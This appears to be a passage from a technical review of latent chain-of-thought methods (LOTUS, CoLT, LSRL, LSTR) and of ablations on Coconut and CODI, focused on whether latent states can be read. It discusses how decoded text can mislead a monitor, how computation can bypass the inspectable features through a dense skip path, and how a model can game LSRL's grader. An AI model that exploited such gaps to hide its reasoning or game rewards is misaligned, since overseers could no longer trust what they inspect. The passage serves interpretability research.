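*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS, which trains latent states so that the model's own output matrix $W$ maps them to the written steps, without a separate decoder. LOTUS thus makes vocabulary projection, which has had mixed success in interpreting Coconut's states, part of the training objective.

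The architecture also differs from Coconut's. After the question come six blocks of 25 vectors each, one block per reasoning step, which start out as learned placeholders. (Six blocks are enough for 99% of the problems.) The model processes all 150 vectors at once, adds the result to the placeholders, and runs again:

$$h^{(0)} = f(E \mid \mathcal{C}), \qquad h^{(t)} = f(E + h^{(t-1)} \mid \mathcal{C})$$

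$E$ holds the placeholders, $\mathcal{C}$ is the cached question, and $f$ is the whole language model. The loop runs for $R = 6$ iterations, however many tokens the steps contain. At the end, the loss compares every vector with one token of the gold trace:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \mathrm{CE}\left(W h^{(R)}_{i,j},\, T_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $T_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of step $i$, $N$ is the number of gold tokens, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a token. The full loss is the loss on the answer plus 0.05 times this term. When the model answers, it attends directly to the final vectors and the question, without converting the blocks into text.

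Carmen's puzzle problem shows how the two methods differ in what they require of a latent state:

| Gold step | SIM-CoT: state $k$ must let the decoder write the step | LOTUS: block $k$ must hold every token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 3 = 30 | enough to identify 10, × and 3 | separate vectors that project to 10, ×, 3, = and 30 |
| 5 × 8 = 40 | enough to identify 5, × and 8 | separate vectors that project to 5, ×, 8, = and 40 |
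| 30 + 40 = 70 | enough to identify 30, + and 40 | separate vectors that project to 30, +, 40, = and 70 |

SIM-CoT's decoder can write 30 even if the first state doesn't contain it, because the decoder is a language model that can multiply and already has "10 × 3 =" in front of it when it predicts the number. If the main model had wrongly arrived at 35, the decoder could still write 30. The third state is more informative. Neither 30 nor 40 appears in the question, and the decoder has no other source for them, so the main model must have computed both. LOTUS reads each vector with a single matrix multiplication and no access to neighbouring tokens. That can't do the arithmetic, so a vector that projects to "30" must already contain the result.

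One test question is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The first three LOTUS blocks open with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, and the model correctly answers 18. The test set's solution divides the problem differently, subtracting the three and the four in a single step. After its opening equation, each block breaks down into stray numbers and punctuation. The fourth block begins with 18 × 2 = 18, which is false.

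The stray material probably appears because the loss sets no target for positions after the end of a step or for blocks after the last step. Carmen's three equations would take up perhaps 25 of the 150 vectors. The rest can carry anything that helps with the answer, and the model can attend to all of them. Fan and colleagues found that cutting each block from 25 vectors to 10 in a trained model lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 64.2%. This doesn't isolate the effect of the unsupervised vectors, because some steps are longer than ten tokens and the model had never trained with blocks that short. But it does mean a reader can't assume the vectors at the end of a block are irrelevant.

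The loss covers only the loop's last iteration, so the states in earlier iterations don't have to be readable. The finished blocks look like a sequence of steps, but the model refined them in parallel and may not have solved the problem in that order.

### How much the written steps add to accuracy

Fan and colleagues also built LOTUS-aux, which keeps the looped architecture but replaces $W$ with a decoder like SIM-CoT's. SIM-CoT's decoder reads one latent state, but this one reads a whole block, and a different block after each iteration. The two versions had the following accuracy on GSM8K.

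| Model | Written CoT | CODI + SIM-CoT | LOTUS | LOTUS-aux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 69.9% |

At three billion parameters, LOTUS comes within 1.5 points of written CoT, while SIM-CoT falls 9.2 points short. Fan and colleagues also claim a gap of less than one point, but only with CODI's loss added, which brings LOTUS to 70.6%. LOTUS's thinking phase takes 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written CoT.

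The first two columns are identical to Wei et al.'s figures, so Fan and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper. Their test with steps in full sentences is a fairer comparison because they ran written CoT themselves. LOTUS scored 68.1% and written CoT 68.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs, and LOTUS took 141 milliseconds to think, compared with 964 for written CoT. This is also a better test of whether the latent states can be inspected, since equations are unusually easy to recognise. But the sentences still describe grade-school arithmetic, and Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether the method transfers to other subjects.

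Their ablations separate the effect of the architecture from that of the written steps. With no supervision on its latent states, the looped three-billion-parameter model scored 63.3%, slightly above SIM-CoT. CODI's loss raised this to 64.4%, and the gold steps raised it to 70.0%. Supervision on the text therefore added almost seven points with the architecture held fixed. It also made the states much more readable, with the gold token ranked first at 70.9% of positions.

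The two routes perform equally well at three billion parameters, but LOTUS-aux does badly on GPT-2, where its scores also varied widely between runs. The direct route is also better for inspection because the reading can't draw on the decoder's own abilities. For example, both versions got a question wrong in which Carla's download restarts partway through and the correct total is 160 minutes. LOTUS-aux's decoder produced 100 + 20 = 120 and 120 + 20 = 140, giving 140 as the result, but the model itself answered 120. A monitor that relied on the decoded text would have misreported the model's answer.

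Other recent methods use the written trace less directly. According to Fan and colleagues, PCCoT refines 24 latent vectors in three parallel rounds and trains them with CODI's loss. KaVa uses the same architecture but trains it to match a compressed copy of the cache that a teacher model builds while writing its steps. On the three-billion-parameter Llama, PCCoT reached 54.7% and KaVa reached 65.7%. KaVa's target comes from written reasoning but isn't itself text, so its states don't need to be readable as words. MUX stays closer to text by training each latent state towards a weighted mixture of several tokens from the same step.

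### CoLT: decoding in both directions

In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that take images as well as text. They train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to use three latent states in place of a written CoT. Training divides each written trace into three parts and ties the states to them. On one benchmark, MMStar, the same model's written reasoning averages 142 tokens, so each state replaces about 47 tokens of prose, much more than a short step like "10 × 3 = 30".

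A small decoder with 0.6 billion parameters works in two directions. In the forward direction, it receives latent state $h_k$ and must write the *next* part of the reasoning, $r_{k+1}$. A state should therefore contain what the model is about to work out. As printed, the forward loss stops one state early, so the decoder has no text to produce from the last latent state before the answer.

In the backward direction, the decoder reads the preceding part of the text, $r_{k-1}$, and turns it into a vector of its own, $\tilde{h}_k$. The loss measures how far this vector points away from the latent state:

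$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bwd}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\| \frac{\tilde{h}_k}{\|\tilde{h}_k\|} - \frac{\mathrm{sg}(h_k)}{\|\mathrm{sg}(h_k)\|} \right\|^2$$

A third loss trains a small network to predict each latent state from the one before it, which should make the sequence more orderly. The model answers questions without the decoder or this network.

Hu and colleagues report that their method averages 79.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 75.7% for written reasoning, 74.0% for SIM-CoT on the same base model and 69.5% for direct answers. Generation on MMStar takes 0.32 seconds, down from 7.24. Accuracy improves most over written reasoning on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, rising from 65.1% to 74.7%. But two other open models of about the same size score almost 87% on that test, so part of the gain may be due to a weak baseline.

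Most of the benefit comes from supervision. The model averages 74.8% on four of the benchmarks with all three losses and 63.6% with none, which is about the same as when it answers directly. The backward loss is the most effective on its own, at 69.3%, compared with 68.0% for the forward loss.

That result is hard to reconcile with the printed equation. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents the backward loss from changing $h_k$, so the loss can train only the decoder to imitate the main model's states. Since the main model answers without the decoder, training the decoder shouldn't improve the main model's accuracy. The code may place the stop-gradient somewhere else, but until someone checks, it's unclear whether text-to-latent training anchors the states to language.

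Like SIM-CoT's loss, the forward loss gives assurance that the decoder can recover text from the state. It is even less certain here that the answer depends on that text, because the model can also attend to the image throughout. To show that the states are readable, Hu and colleagues decode two examples, a visual pattern puzzle and a counting problem. Both decoded texts are coherent, but two examples are too few to establish how often that happens.

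### LSRL: grading the text at each depth

The methods so far train latent states on correct written steps. Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, has another model grade whatever text the states produce. The method applies to Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model with recurrent depth. Ren takes the latent state after each of eight passes through the repeating block and lets Huginn's final layers write a passage of text from it. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano then scores the passage for the quality of its reasoning, $\hat{q}_k$, and for progress on the problem, $\hat{p}_k$. These scores become part of a reward for reinforcement learning:

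$$R_k = 0.5\,\hat{q}_k + 0.5\,\hat{p}_k, \qquad R_{\text{total}} = 0.7 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct answer}] + 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1} R_k$$

Huginn attempts each problem eight times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Ren used only 500 GSM8K problems and updated 0.17% of the parameters.

LSRL raised accuracy on GSM8K from 13.5% to 17.8%. Rewarding only the final answer gave 14.5%, so most of the gain came from grading the intermediate text. Running the original model for 32 passes reached 24.9% but took four times the computation. On MATH, which has harder problems, LSRL improved accuracy by only 1.3 points.

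Ren says the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favour the correct answer. But the formula as printed adds up the scores from all eight depths without averaging them. Each $R_k$ can be as high as 1, so the graded text can contribute about 2.3 to the reward and a correct answer only 0.7. An attempt with a wrong answer and eight convincing passages can therefore receive a much higher reward than one with the right answer and eight poor passages.

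The grader's weaknesses therefore matter. Ren notes that GPT-4.1-nano sometimes gives too much credit to arithmetic with mismatched units, which lets the model game the reward. SIM-CoT and LOTUS compare the recovered text with a correct step, whereas LSRL rewards text that a small language model rates as good reasoning. A latent state can earn that reward without containing a correct step, let alone the step that leads to the answer.

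Huginn must pass its latent state from one depth to the next, so the state plays a real part in the computation. But writing a passage of text requires many further runs of the network, and some of the reasoning may take place during those runs. In Ren's example, John makes 25 planks from each of 30 trees, turns every 15 planks into a table, sells the tables for $300 each and pays $3,000 for labour. The text from the third depth multiplies the number of planks by the price of a table and gives a profit of $222,000. By the eighth depth the model has reached the correct answer, $12,000. The decoded passages alone don't show whether the model corrected a real mistake between those depths or the mistake existed only in the text.

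## LSTR: latent steps computed through a few sparse features

SIM-CoT, LOTUS, CoLT and LSRL all recover text from a latent state that the model has already computed. LSTR, short for Latent Sparse Transcoder Reasoning, changes how the model computes that state. *Beyond Dense States* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a transcoder inside the reasoning loop, so that each new latent state comes partly from a small set of active features. Researchers usually attach a transcoder to a finished model to study it, but in LSTR the features do some of the reasoning, so a person who could name them would know part of what each step did. The rest of the state comes through a dense skip path, which has no sparsity limit.

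### Targets built from word embeddings

LSTR still learns from written steps. It takes its training targets from CoLaR, a dense method that Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, developed to shorten reasoning. The method cuts the gold trace into blocks of $r$ tokens and turns each block into one latent state:

$$z_t^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} \sum_{j \in B_t} e_j$$

$B_t$ is the $t$-th block and $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$. The entries of the embeddings centre on zero, and if different tokens are roughly uncorrelated, adding $r$ embeddings multiplies the variance by $r$. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{r}$ returns the variance to its usual level, whereas an ordinary average would shrink it to $1/r$ of that level. When Tan and colleagues used the ordinary average with blocks of five, mean accuracy on four test sets fell from 41.7% to 38.3%.

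In their own example trace, each equation takes seven tokens, because its opening and closing brackets count as one each. If Carmen's three equations follow the same pattern, blocks of five divide them like this:

```
state 1: « 10 × 3 =        state 2: 30 » « 5 ×        state 3: 8 = 40 » «
state 4: 30 + 40 = 70      state 5: »
```

The blocks don't line up with the boundaries between steps. State 2 combines the result of the first multiplication with the start of the second, and only state 4 happens to contain a whole equation. A sum also loses the order of its tokens, so "16 − 7 = 9" and "16 − 9 = 7" have the same target. The model can often work out the order from the question, but someone who sees only the state can't.

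The latent states are easy to compare with words, because a reader can measure the angle between a state and every token embedding and list the closest tokens. Tan and colleagues did this for a problem about the price of spoons, and the tokens closest to the seven latent states showed both steps, 21 / 7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15. This is a single example, but there is a clear reason for the method to work, since training pushes each state towards a sum of those same embeddings.

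A second training task ties the model to language more directly. At each latent step, the ordinary output head has to predict one token drawn at random from the next block. For state 2 in Carmen's problem, that token might be "30" on one pass and "5" on another. Over many passes, the head learns to spread its probability across the tokens in the block, so the hidden state that produces the next latent state must also contain information about the words in that block. When Tan and colleagues removed the reasoning tokens from this loss, CoLaR's accuracy fell only slightly, by 1.6 points with blocks of five and 0.6 points with blocks of two.

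Like Thinking States, both methods use teacher forcing, so training can process a whole trace in one parallel pass.

There is some evidence against targets of this type. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports an experiment with GPT-2 in which each latent state had to match the average embedding of a whole reasoning step. Accuracy was 23.2%, compared with 31.2% without that target. Replacing the target with a text decoder like SIM-CoT's gave 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two. In another test, a model given the correct averages only had to produce the answer, but reached just 41.23%. The last step of a trace normally contains the answer, so a model given the steps as text could presumably copy it almost every time. Averaging a whole step evidently discards a lot of information. LSTR's blocks are shorter than a step, especially at $r = 2$, so its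 targets should lose less.

CoLaR and LSTR produce the next state differently. CoLaR uses a three-layer network that outputs a mean and a spread for every entry, then samples the state from that distribution. The randomness lets the model try several chains for one question, and reinforcement learning can then favour those that end in a correct answer. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on MATH from 8.9% to 14.3% and cut the chain from 57 latent states to 10. However, the reward depends only on the answer, so nothing at that stage keeps the states close to sums of word embeddings. LSTR drops the sampling and reinforcement learning, and replaces the three-layer network with its transcoder.

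### The transition module

The module takes the model's hidden state $h_t$ and predicts the next latent state $\hat{z}_{t+1}$:

$$s_t = \text{Top-}k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h_t - \mu) + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = W_{\text{skip}} h_t + W_{\text{dec}} s_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation finds the active features. It subtracts the average hidden state $\mu$, and each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly one feature is present. ReLU sets negative values to zero, then Top-k keeps the $k$ largest. In the second equation, each remaining feature adds its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, in proportion to its activation. These columns all have length one, so the activation alone determines the size of a feature's contribution. The skip path, $W_{\text{skip}} h_t$, adds a linear transformation of the entire hidden state.

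A toy step with two-number states, four features and $k = 2$ shows both paths (with $\mu$ and the biases at zero):

```
hidden state (3, 2);  features detect (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (-1, 1);  activations 3, 2, 5, 0
keep the two largest: 3, 0, 5, 0
features add (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (-1, 0)
sparse update 3 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 7)
skip path, here a swap of the two entries: (2, 3)
next latent state (3, 7) + (2, 3) = (5, 10)
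```

Top-k discarded the second feature, whose activation was 2. But the skip path passed on both numbers in the hidden state, so anyone who knew about the swap could recover them exactly.

Wang and colleagues built their main model on Llama-3.2-1B, which they froze apart from small trainable adapters. The module has 32,768 features, 16 times the model's hidden size of 2,048, and at most 128 of them (one in 256) are active at any step. The paper reports that the module has 138.45 million parameters, which is consistent with about 67.1 million each for the encoder and decoder, 4.2 million for the skip path, and the rest for biases. The skip path therefore has only 3% of the module's parameters, although that doesn't determine how much information it carries.

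### What the losses reward

Besides the loss on tokens, three terms train the transition:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = L_{\text{FVU}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{skip}} + \lambda_a L_{\text{ghost}}$$

The first is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$L_{\text{FVU}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}^*\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(z_{t+1}^*)}$$

This normalized error is zero when the module predicts every target perfectly, and one when it does only as well as always predicting the average target. Dividing by the variance makes the error comparable across values of $r$. Selecting the top $k$ features has no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if the selection step weren't there.

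The ghost term deals with dead features. In a dictionary of 32,768, many features may never reach the top 128, and a feature that never becomes active doesn't learn from the main loss. The ghost term asks those features to predict whatever the module got wrong:

$$L_{\text{ghost}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{enc}(h_t)_{\text{dead}} - (z_{t+1}^* - \hat{z}_{t+1}) \big\|^2$$

Suppose the correct target in the toy example is (7, 10). The error is then (2, 0), which is what the discarded second feature would have added. If that feature had stayed inactive throughout training, the ghost term would push it towards supplying the missing (2, 0).

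The remaining term trains the skip path:

$$L_{\text{skip}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(W_{\text{skip}} h_t + b_{\text{dec}}) - z_{t+1}^*\big\|^2$$

Wang and colleagues want the skip path to carry a smooth, predictable background and the features to add the new content of each reasoning step. They say that this loss stops the new content from leaking into the skip path. But the formula compares the skip path's output with the *whole* target, so it trains the skip path to predict as much of the target as a linear map can, including the reasoning. The model's output head is also a linear map, and it predicts upcoming tokens from the hidden state quite well, so a linear skip path may be able to predict much of the next block.

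Wang and colleagues also start the skip path at zero, so that latent steps are at first computed only through the sparse features, but nothing keeps the skip path small afterwards.

The features learn to supply what the skip path misses, so each one corrects a dense prediction. In the toy example, the features add (3, 7), while the model receives (5, 10). Even if a feature pointed towards the word "30", a reader would need to know what the skip path contributed before concluding that the latent state represented 30.

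### Accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained LSTR on GSM8K-Aug and tested it on that set, on GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, and on SVAMP and MultiArith, which contain simpler problems. All scores below are for the one-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | GSM8K-Aug | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith | Average | Steps or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 49.4% | 11.9% | 59.8% | 93.2% | 53.6% | 21.4 |
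| CoLaR, r = 2 | 40.1% | 9.1% | 54.9% | 91.3% | 48.8% | 10.0 |
| LSTR, r = 2 | 40.2% | 8.8% | 53.9% | 90.5% | 48.4% | 11.4 |
| CoLaR, r = 5 | 26.8% | 5.9% | 48.4% | 86.4% | 41.7% | 4.6 |
| LSTR, r = 5 | 29.5% | 6.3% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 43.3% | 4.7 |

LSTR is 1.6 points ahead of CoLaR at $r = 5$ and 0.4 points behind at $r = 2$. (CoLaR's four scores at $r = 5$ actually average 41.9%, which would make the lead 1.4 points.) These results suggest that forcing part of each transition through sparse features reduces accuracy little or not at all compared with a similar dense method.

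The comparison isn't tightly controlled. Wang and colleagues say they implemented all the baselines with CoLaR's code, but every baseline score and confidence interval is identical to the one in Tan and colleagues' earlier paper, so they probably took the numbers from there. Both groups stopped training after 50 epochs or 12 hours, but the CoLaR team had eight A100 GPUs and the LSTR team had two RTX PRO 6000s. CoLaR's confidence intervals come from testing one trained model five times, so they don't measure how much accuracy would vary between training runs.

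The closest dense equivalent to LSTR is a version of CoLaR without random sampling, since LSTR doesn't sample its states either. It averages 41.3% at $r = 5$ and 48.2% at $r = 2$, slightly below LSTR both times. LSTR's module is roughly ten times the size of CoLaR's three-layer network, which may account for some of the difference.

LSTR and CoLaR both do badly compared with other methods. Training setups differ between research groups, so it is safer to compare each method with its own written CoT baseline. At $r = 2$, LSTR and CoLaR both fall about 9 points short of that baseline on GSM8K-Aug, while on a Llama of the same size CODI fell 6 points short and LOTUS about 1. The table in the LSTR paper lists CODI as "Distill" at 13.3%, far below the 55.6% that Shen and colleagues reported. The lower figure comes from Tan and colleagues' attempt to reproduce CODI before its code was available.

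The gap is much larger on harder mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained two bigger models on MATH with $r = 2$ and $k = 128$. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LSTR scored 15.9%, CoLaR 16.5% and written CoT 35.2%. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 10.9%, 8.0% and 24.1%. LSTR was less than half as accurate as written CoT on both models. The sparse features are probably not the main cause, because CoLaR, which is dense, did about as badly. Tan and colleagues got much better results from CoLaR on an eight-billion-parameter Llama with a different training and testing procedure. It scored 45.8% on the MATH-500 subset, against 54.6% for written CoT. The training recipe may therefore explain part of LSTR's shortfall, but we can't tell from these numbers whether LSTR would improve as much with Tan and colleagues' procedure.

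### Speed and memory

An LSTR step takes 10.66 milliseconds, compared with 8.98 for a CoLaR step and 9.26 for a written token. The model has to score all 32,768 features and find the 128 largest before it can continue. LSTR still finishes sooner than written CoT because it takes about half as many steps. On GSM8K-Aug, multiplying the time per step by the number of steps gives 140.5 milliseconds for LSTR and 237.1 for written CoT, a reduction of about 41%.

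The same calculation gives 114 milliseconds for CoLaR, so the sparse module makes latent reasoning roughly 23% slower. Wang and colleagues describe LSTR as needing slightly fewer steps than CoLaR at $r = 2$, but their table shows averages of 11.4 steps for LSTR and 10.0 for CoLaR. Peak memory rises from 5.21 to 5.66 gigabytes. The added time and memory are a small drawback if the features make the reasoning easier to inspect.

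### Changing k after training

A user can change $k$ when running the model, without retraining it. Wang and colleagues tested their model, trained with $k = 128$ and $r = 2$, at other values of $k$. Accuracy rose smoothly as they allowed more features and then levelled off, while the number of latent steps hardly changed. They call this "semantic resolution control".

$k$ sets only how many features may be active, although the name suggests control over meaning. In the toy example, $k = 1$ gives the state (5, 7), $k = 2$ gives (5, 10) and $k = 3$ gives (7, 10). These changes don't depend on what the features represent. Lowering $k$ removes the features with the weakest activations, even if one of them distinguishes multiplication from addition. A person can't use $k$ to make the model ignore prices or check its division. They would have to know what a particular feature does and alter it,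 as Wang and colleagues attempt in a separate experiment.

The drop in accuracy at low $k$ is also hard to interpret. It shows that the model uses the weaker features collectively. But the model was trained with 128 features, so using fewer produces latent states unlike those in training, which could cause mistakes by itself. Lowering $k$ doesn't make the features easier to understand either, since it only switches some of them off. Wang and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions use similar numbers of active features on average, so we can't learn much about the quality of the reasoning from the count.

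CoLaR offers a comparable control over the block size $r$. Tan and colleagues vary $r$ from one to five during training, so a user can then ask the same model for a shorter or longer chain. Both $r$ and $k$ regulate the model's capacity for reasoning, but $k$ affects only the part of each transition that goes through the features.

### How narrow the bottleneck is

The figures here are upper limits on how much information can pass through each sparse step, calculated from the published settings. They do not measure how much the model transmits.

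Picking one of 32,768 features conveys 15 bits. Picking 128 of them in order would convey 1,920 bits, but the order makes no difference, which takes away about 716:

$$\log_2 \binom{32768}{128} \approx 1{,}203 \text{ bits}$$

This counts only *which* features are active. Each activation also has a strength, and the strengths could add another 2,048 bits at 16 bits each.

Written text carries far less information. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) puts the limit at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 150,000, which is close to the vocabulary size of the Qwen2.5 models that Amos and colleagues used. An eight-token thought in Thinking States can therefore carry at most about 140 bits. A fully dense state is at the other extreme. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calculates 40,960 bits for a hidden state with 2,560 entries of 16 bits each, and the same calculation gives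 32,768 bits for LSTR's 2,048 entries.

| What passes at one step | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Two written tokens, which one LSTR step replaces at r = 2 | about 34 bits |
| An eight-token written thought | about 140 bits |
| The choice of 128 features | about 1,200 bits |
| The choice of features and their strengths | about 3,250 bits |
| A dense state | 32,768 bits |

The bottleneck is narrow compared with a dense state, but it can still carry far more information than text. The choice of which features are active could alone carry more than eight times as much information as the written thought, and about 11 active features would be enough to match the written thought.

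Real messages fall well below these limits. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* points out that grammar and meaning rule out most possible strings of tokens, so written reasoning carries much less information than its maximum. LSTR doesn't use all combinations of features equally either. Wang and colleagues measured a Gini coefficient of 0.93 for its feature use, where zero means every feature is active equally often and values near one mean a few features account for almost all the activity. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which makes a similar calculation for compressed tool outputs, adds that the usable information depends on how well one component can encode it and another can decode it.

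That difference can be large. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* calculates that 7 to 17 tokens can hold the entire state an agent must remember in its benchmark. In practice, the language model needed about 20 tokens of plain English for *each component* of the state to read it reliably.

Even so, the upper limits matter for inspection. LSTR takes about 13 steps on a GSM8K-Aug problem, so a full explanation could have to cover nearly 1,700 feature activations, whereas the same reasoning written out averages 26 tokens. An inspector who looks at only the five strongest features in each step leaves up to 123 others unexamined, and those could easily encode another number or a different plan. Training with a much smaller $k$ would reduce the problem, if the model could still reason accurately and didn't move the computation elsewhere.

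### The route around the features

The skip path is an obvious way for computation to bypass the sparse features. If every feature were zero, the next latent state would still be $W_{\text{skip}} h_t + b_{\text{dec}}$, a dense vector with 2,048 entries. The Top-k rule doesn't limit this vector, and a full-rank skip matrix can preserve everything in the hidden state, as the swap did in the toy example. The 1,200-bit figure therefore covers only the sparse branch of the transition, not all the information that reaches the next step.

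We need experiments to tell how much of the reasoning goes through each path. When Wang and colleagues switched off each path in turn, average accuracy fell both times, so both contribute something. It would also help to know how much of the target's variance the skip path explains by itself. If it explained only a little, and that part was the same for almost every problem, describing the skip path as background would be convincing.

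Two changes to the design could make this easier to establish. Training without the skip path would force every new latent state through the features. A milder option is to limit the rank of the skip matrix. With a rank of 8, for example, the skip path could pass only eight independent numbers, or roughly 128 bits at 16 bits each, and an inspector could record all eight alongside the active features. Either change might reduce accuracy, because the skip path compensates for what a small set of features can't represent.

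Neither would make the features a complete account, though, because LSTR, like Thinking States, keeps the cache. In Carmen's problem, the 30 could reach the final addition through the cache even if no feature in the latest transition represented it.

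## Experiments that remove or alter latent states

Being able to read a model's latent steps matters little if the model gives the same answers without them. The simplest way to test whether it does is to stop the model partway through those steps and make it answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this with Coconut and CODI, and the result depended heavily on the task.

### Stopping the latent steps early

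They trained both methods on GPT-2 Small and the one-billion-parameter Llama, with six latent steps, separately on GSM8K-Aug, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The last two datasets test logic with made-up words. A ProsQA problem might include the rules "Every bompus is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a zhorpus" among many irrelevant ones. Given that Tom is a bompus, the model has to conclude that he is a zhorpus. PrOntoQA problems take six steps and ProsQA problems take three to six.

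Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped models early by inserting the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five steps. They then looked for the step after which the answer stays the same as with all six. Suppose that after zero to six steps, a model's answers to Carmen's problem are 12, 70, 40, 70, 70, 70 and 70. The answer is stable from the third step on, so the model needs three of the six steps, or half. For models that write their reasoning, the researchers removed whole written steps instead. The table shows the average share of steps each model needed.

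| Task and base model | Written CoT | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Aug, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K-Aug, Llama | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic datasets, the latent models almost never need their latent steps, while the models that write their steps need 47% to 98% of them. On GSM8K-Aug, every model needs some of its steps. Part of the gap between written and latent steps arises because the last written step usually contains the answer, which the model only has to copy. The comparison between tasks is more informative because the latent models work the same way on all three datasets.

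Stopping early could still miss something, such as latent steps that make the model more confident without changing its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this and found that on the logic tasks the probability of the final answer stays near 1 however many steps the model takes. They also left all six steps in place but replaced each latent state with the average state for that position, which removes whatever is specific to the problem. On the logic tasks, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8K-Aug it fell, and it is useful to compare the loss with how far each model had been ahead of one trained to answer directly:

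| Model on GSM8K-Aug | Accuracy | Lead over direct answering | Loss with average states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 16.3 points | 26.0 points |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 25.4 points | 31.5 points |
| Coconut, Llama | 35.7% | 5.6 points | 5.8 points |
| CODI, Llama | 56.0% | 25.9 points | 25.0 points |

With Llama, the accuracy lost by replacing latent states with average states almost exactly cancels the lead over direct answering. The GPT-2 models end up below direct answering, so either they never learned to solve problems without latent steps or the average states push them toward wrong answers.

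A Coconut model that gives the same answers to logic problems with no latent steps can't depend on those steps for a search. The logic results therefore weaken a popular explanation of why latent reasoning works. Hao and colleagues had suggested that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching several chains of rules in parallel, with a single latent state holding more than one candidate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that the model may search while it reads the question, or when it isn't stopped early. They also cite work by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found parallel search in models trained from scratch to use latent reasoning but not in models fine-tuned to use it, as Coconut and CODI normally are.

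### One model that answers in three ways

If the latent steps contribute nothing on ProsQA, why does Coconut on GPT-2 score 98.0% when a model trained to answer directly scores 76.0%? One difference is the training data. Coconut learns from the gold traces, while the direct model sees only questions and answers. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the latent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that can answer directly, reason in latent steps or write their steps out. A marker after the question selects the mode, and the loss adds the three tasks together:

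$$L = \alpha L_{\text{latent}} + \beta L_{\text{written}} + \gamma L_{\text{direct}}$$

CODI's training also includes its usual loss term that compares hidden states. All three modes share the same weights and training data, so any difference between them should come from what the model does when it answers.

On ProsQA, the Coconut version on GPT-2 scored 94.2% both with and without latent steps. On both logic datasets, every latent mode scored within 0.4 points of direct answering. The model had evidently learned something from the traces that it could use without intermediate steps. Writing the steps out lowered its ProsQA score to 88.2%.

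On GSM8K-Aug the comparison came out as follows.

| Latent method and base model | Direct | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

Latent steps clearly help only in the CODI model on GPT-2. This seems to contradict the average-state experiment, in which CODI on Llama lost 25 points.

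This is probably because joint training weakened the latent mode. CODI on Llama scores 56.0% when trained only for latent reasoning, but its latent mode scores 33.7% when trained jointly with two others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the checkpoint with the best harmonic mean across the three modes, which favours a compromise. The control therefore shows that the traces account for some of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning, since direct answering on Llama rose from 30.1% to 36.1% in the joint CODI model. It doesn't explain the remaining 20 points up to 56.0%. Results also vary between attempts. Cywiński and colleagues, whose 2025 blog post was the source of the design, trained the same kind of CODI model on Llama and got 36.7% with direct answers and 41.6% with latent steps.

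The safest reading is that latent steps do real work for arithmetic, at least in CODI, and very little on these logic puzzles.

### Perturbing and swapping latent states

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reached a harsher conclusion about Coconut, describing its latent states as placeholders. The researchers trained four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on PrOntoQA, once with written steps and once with five latent steps, then interfered with the steps in two ways.

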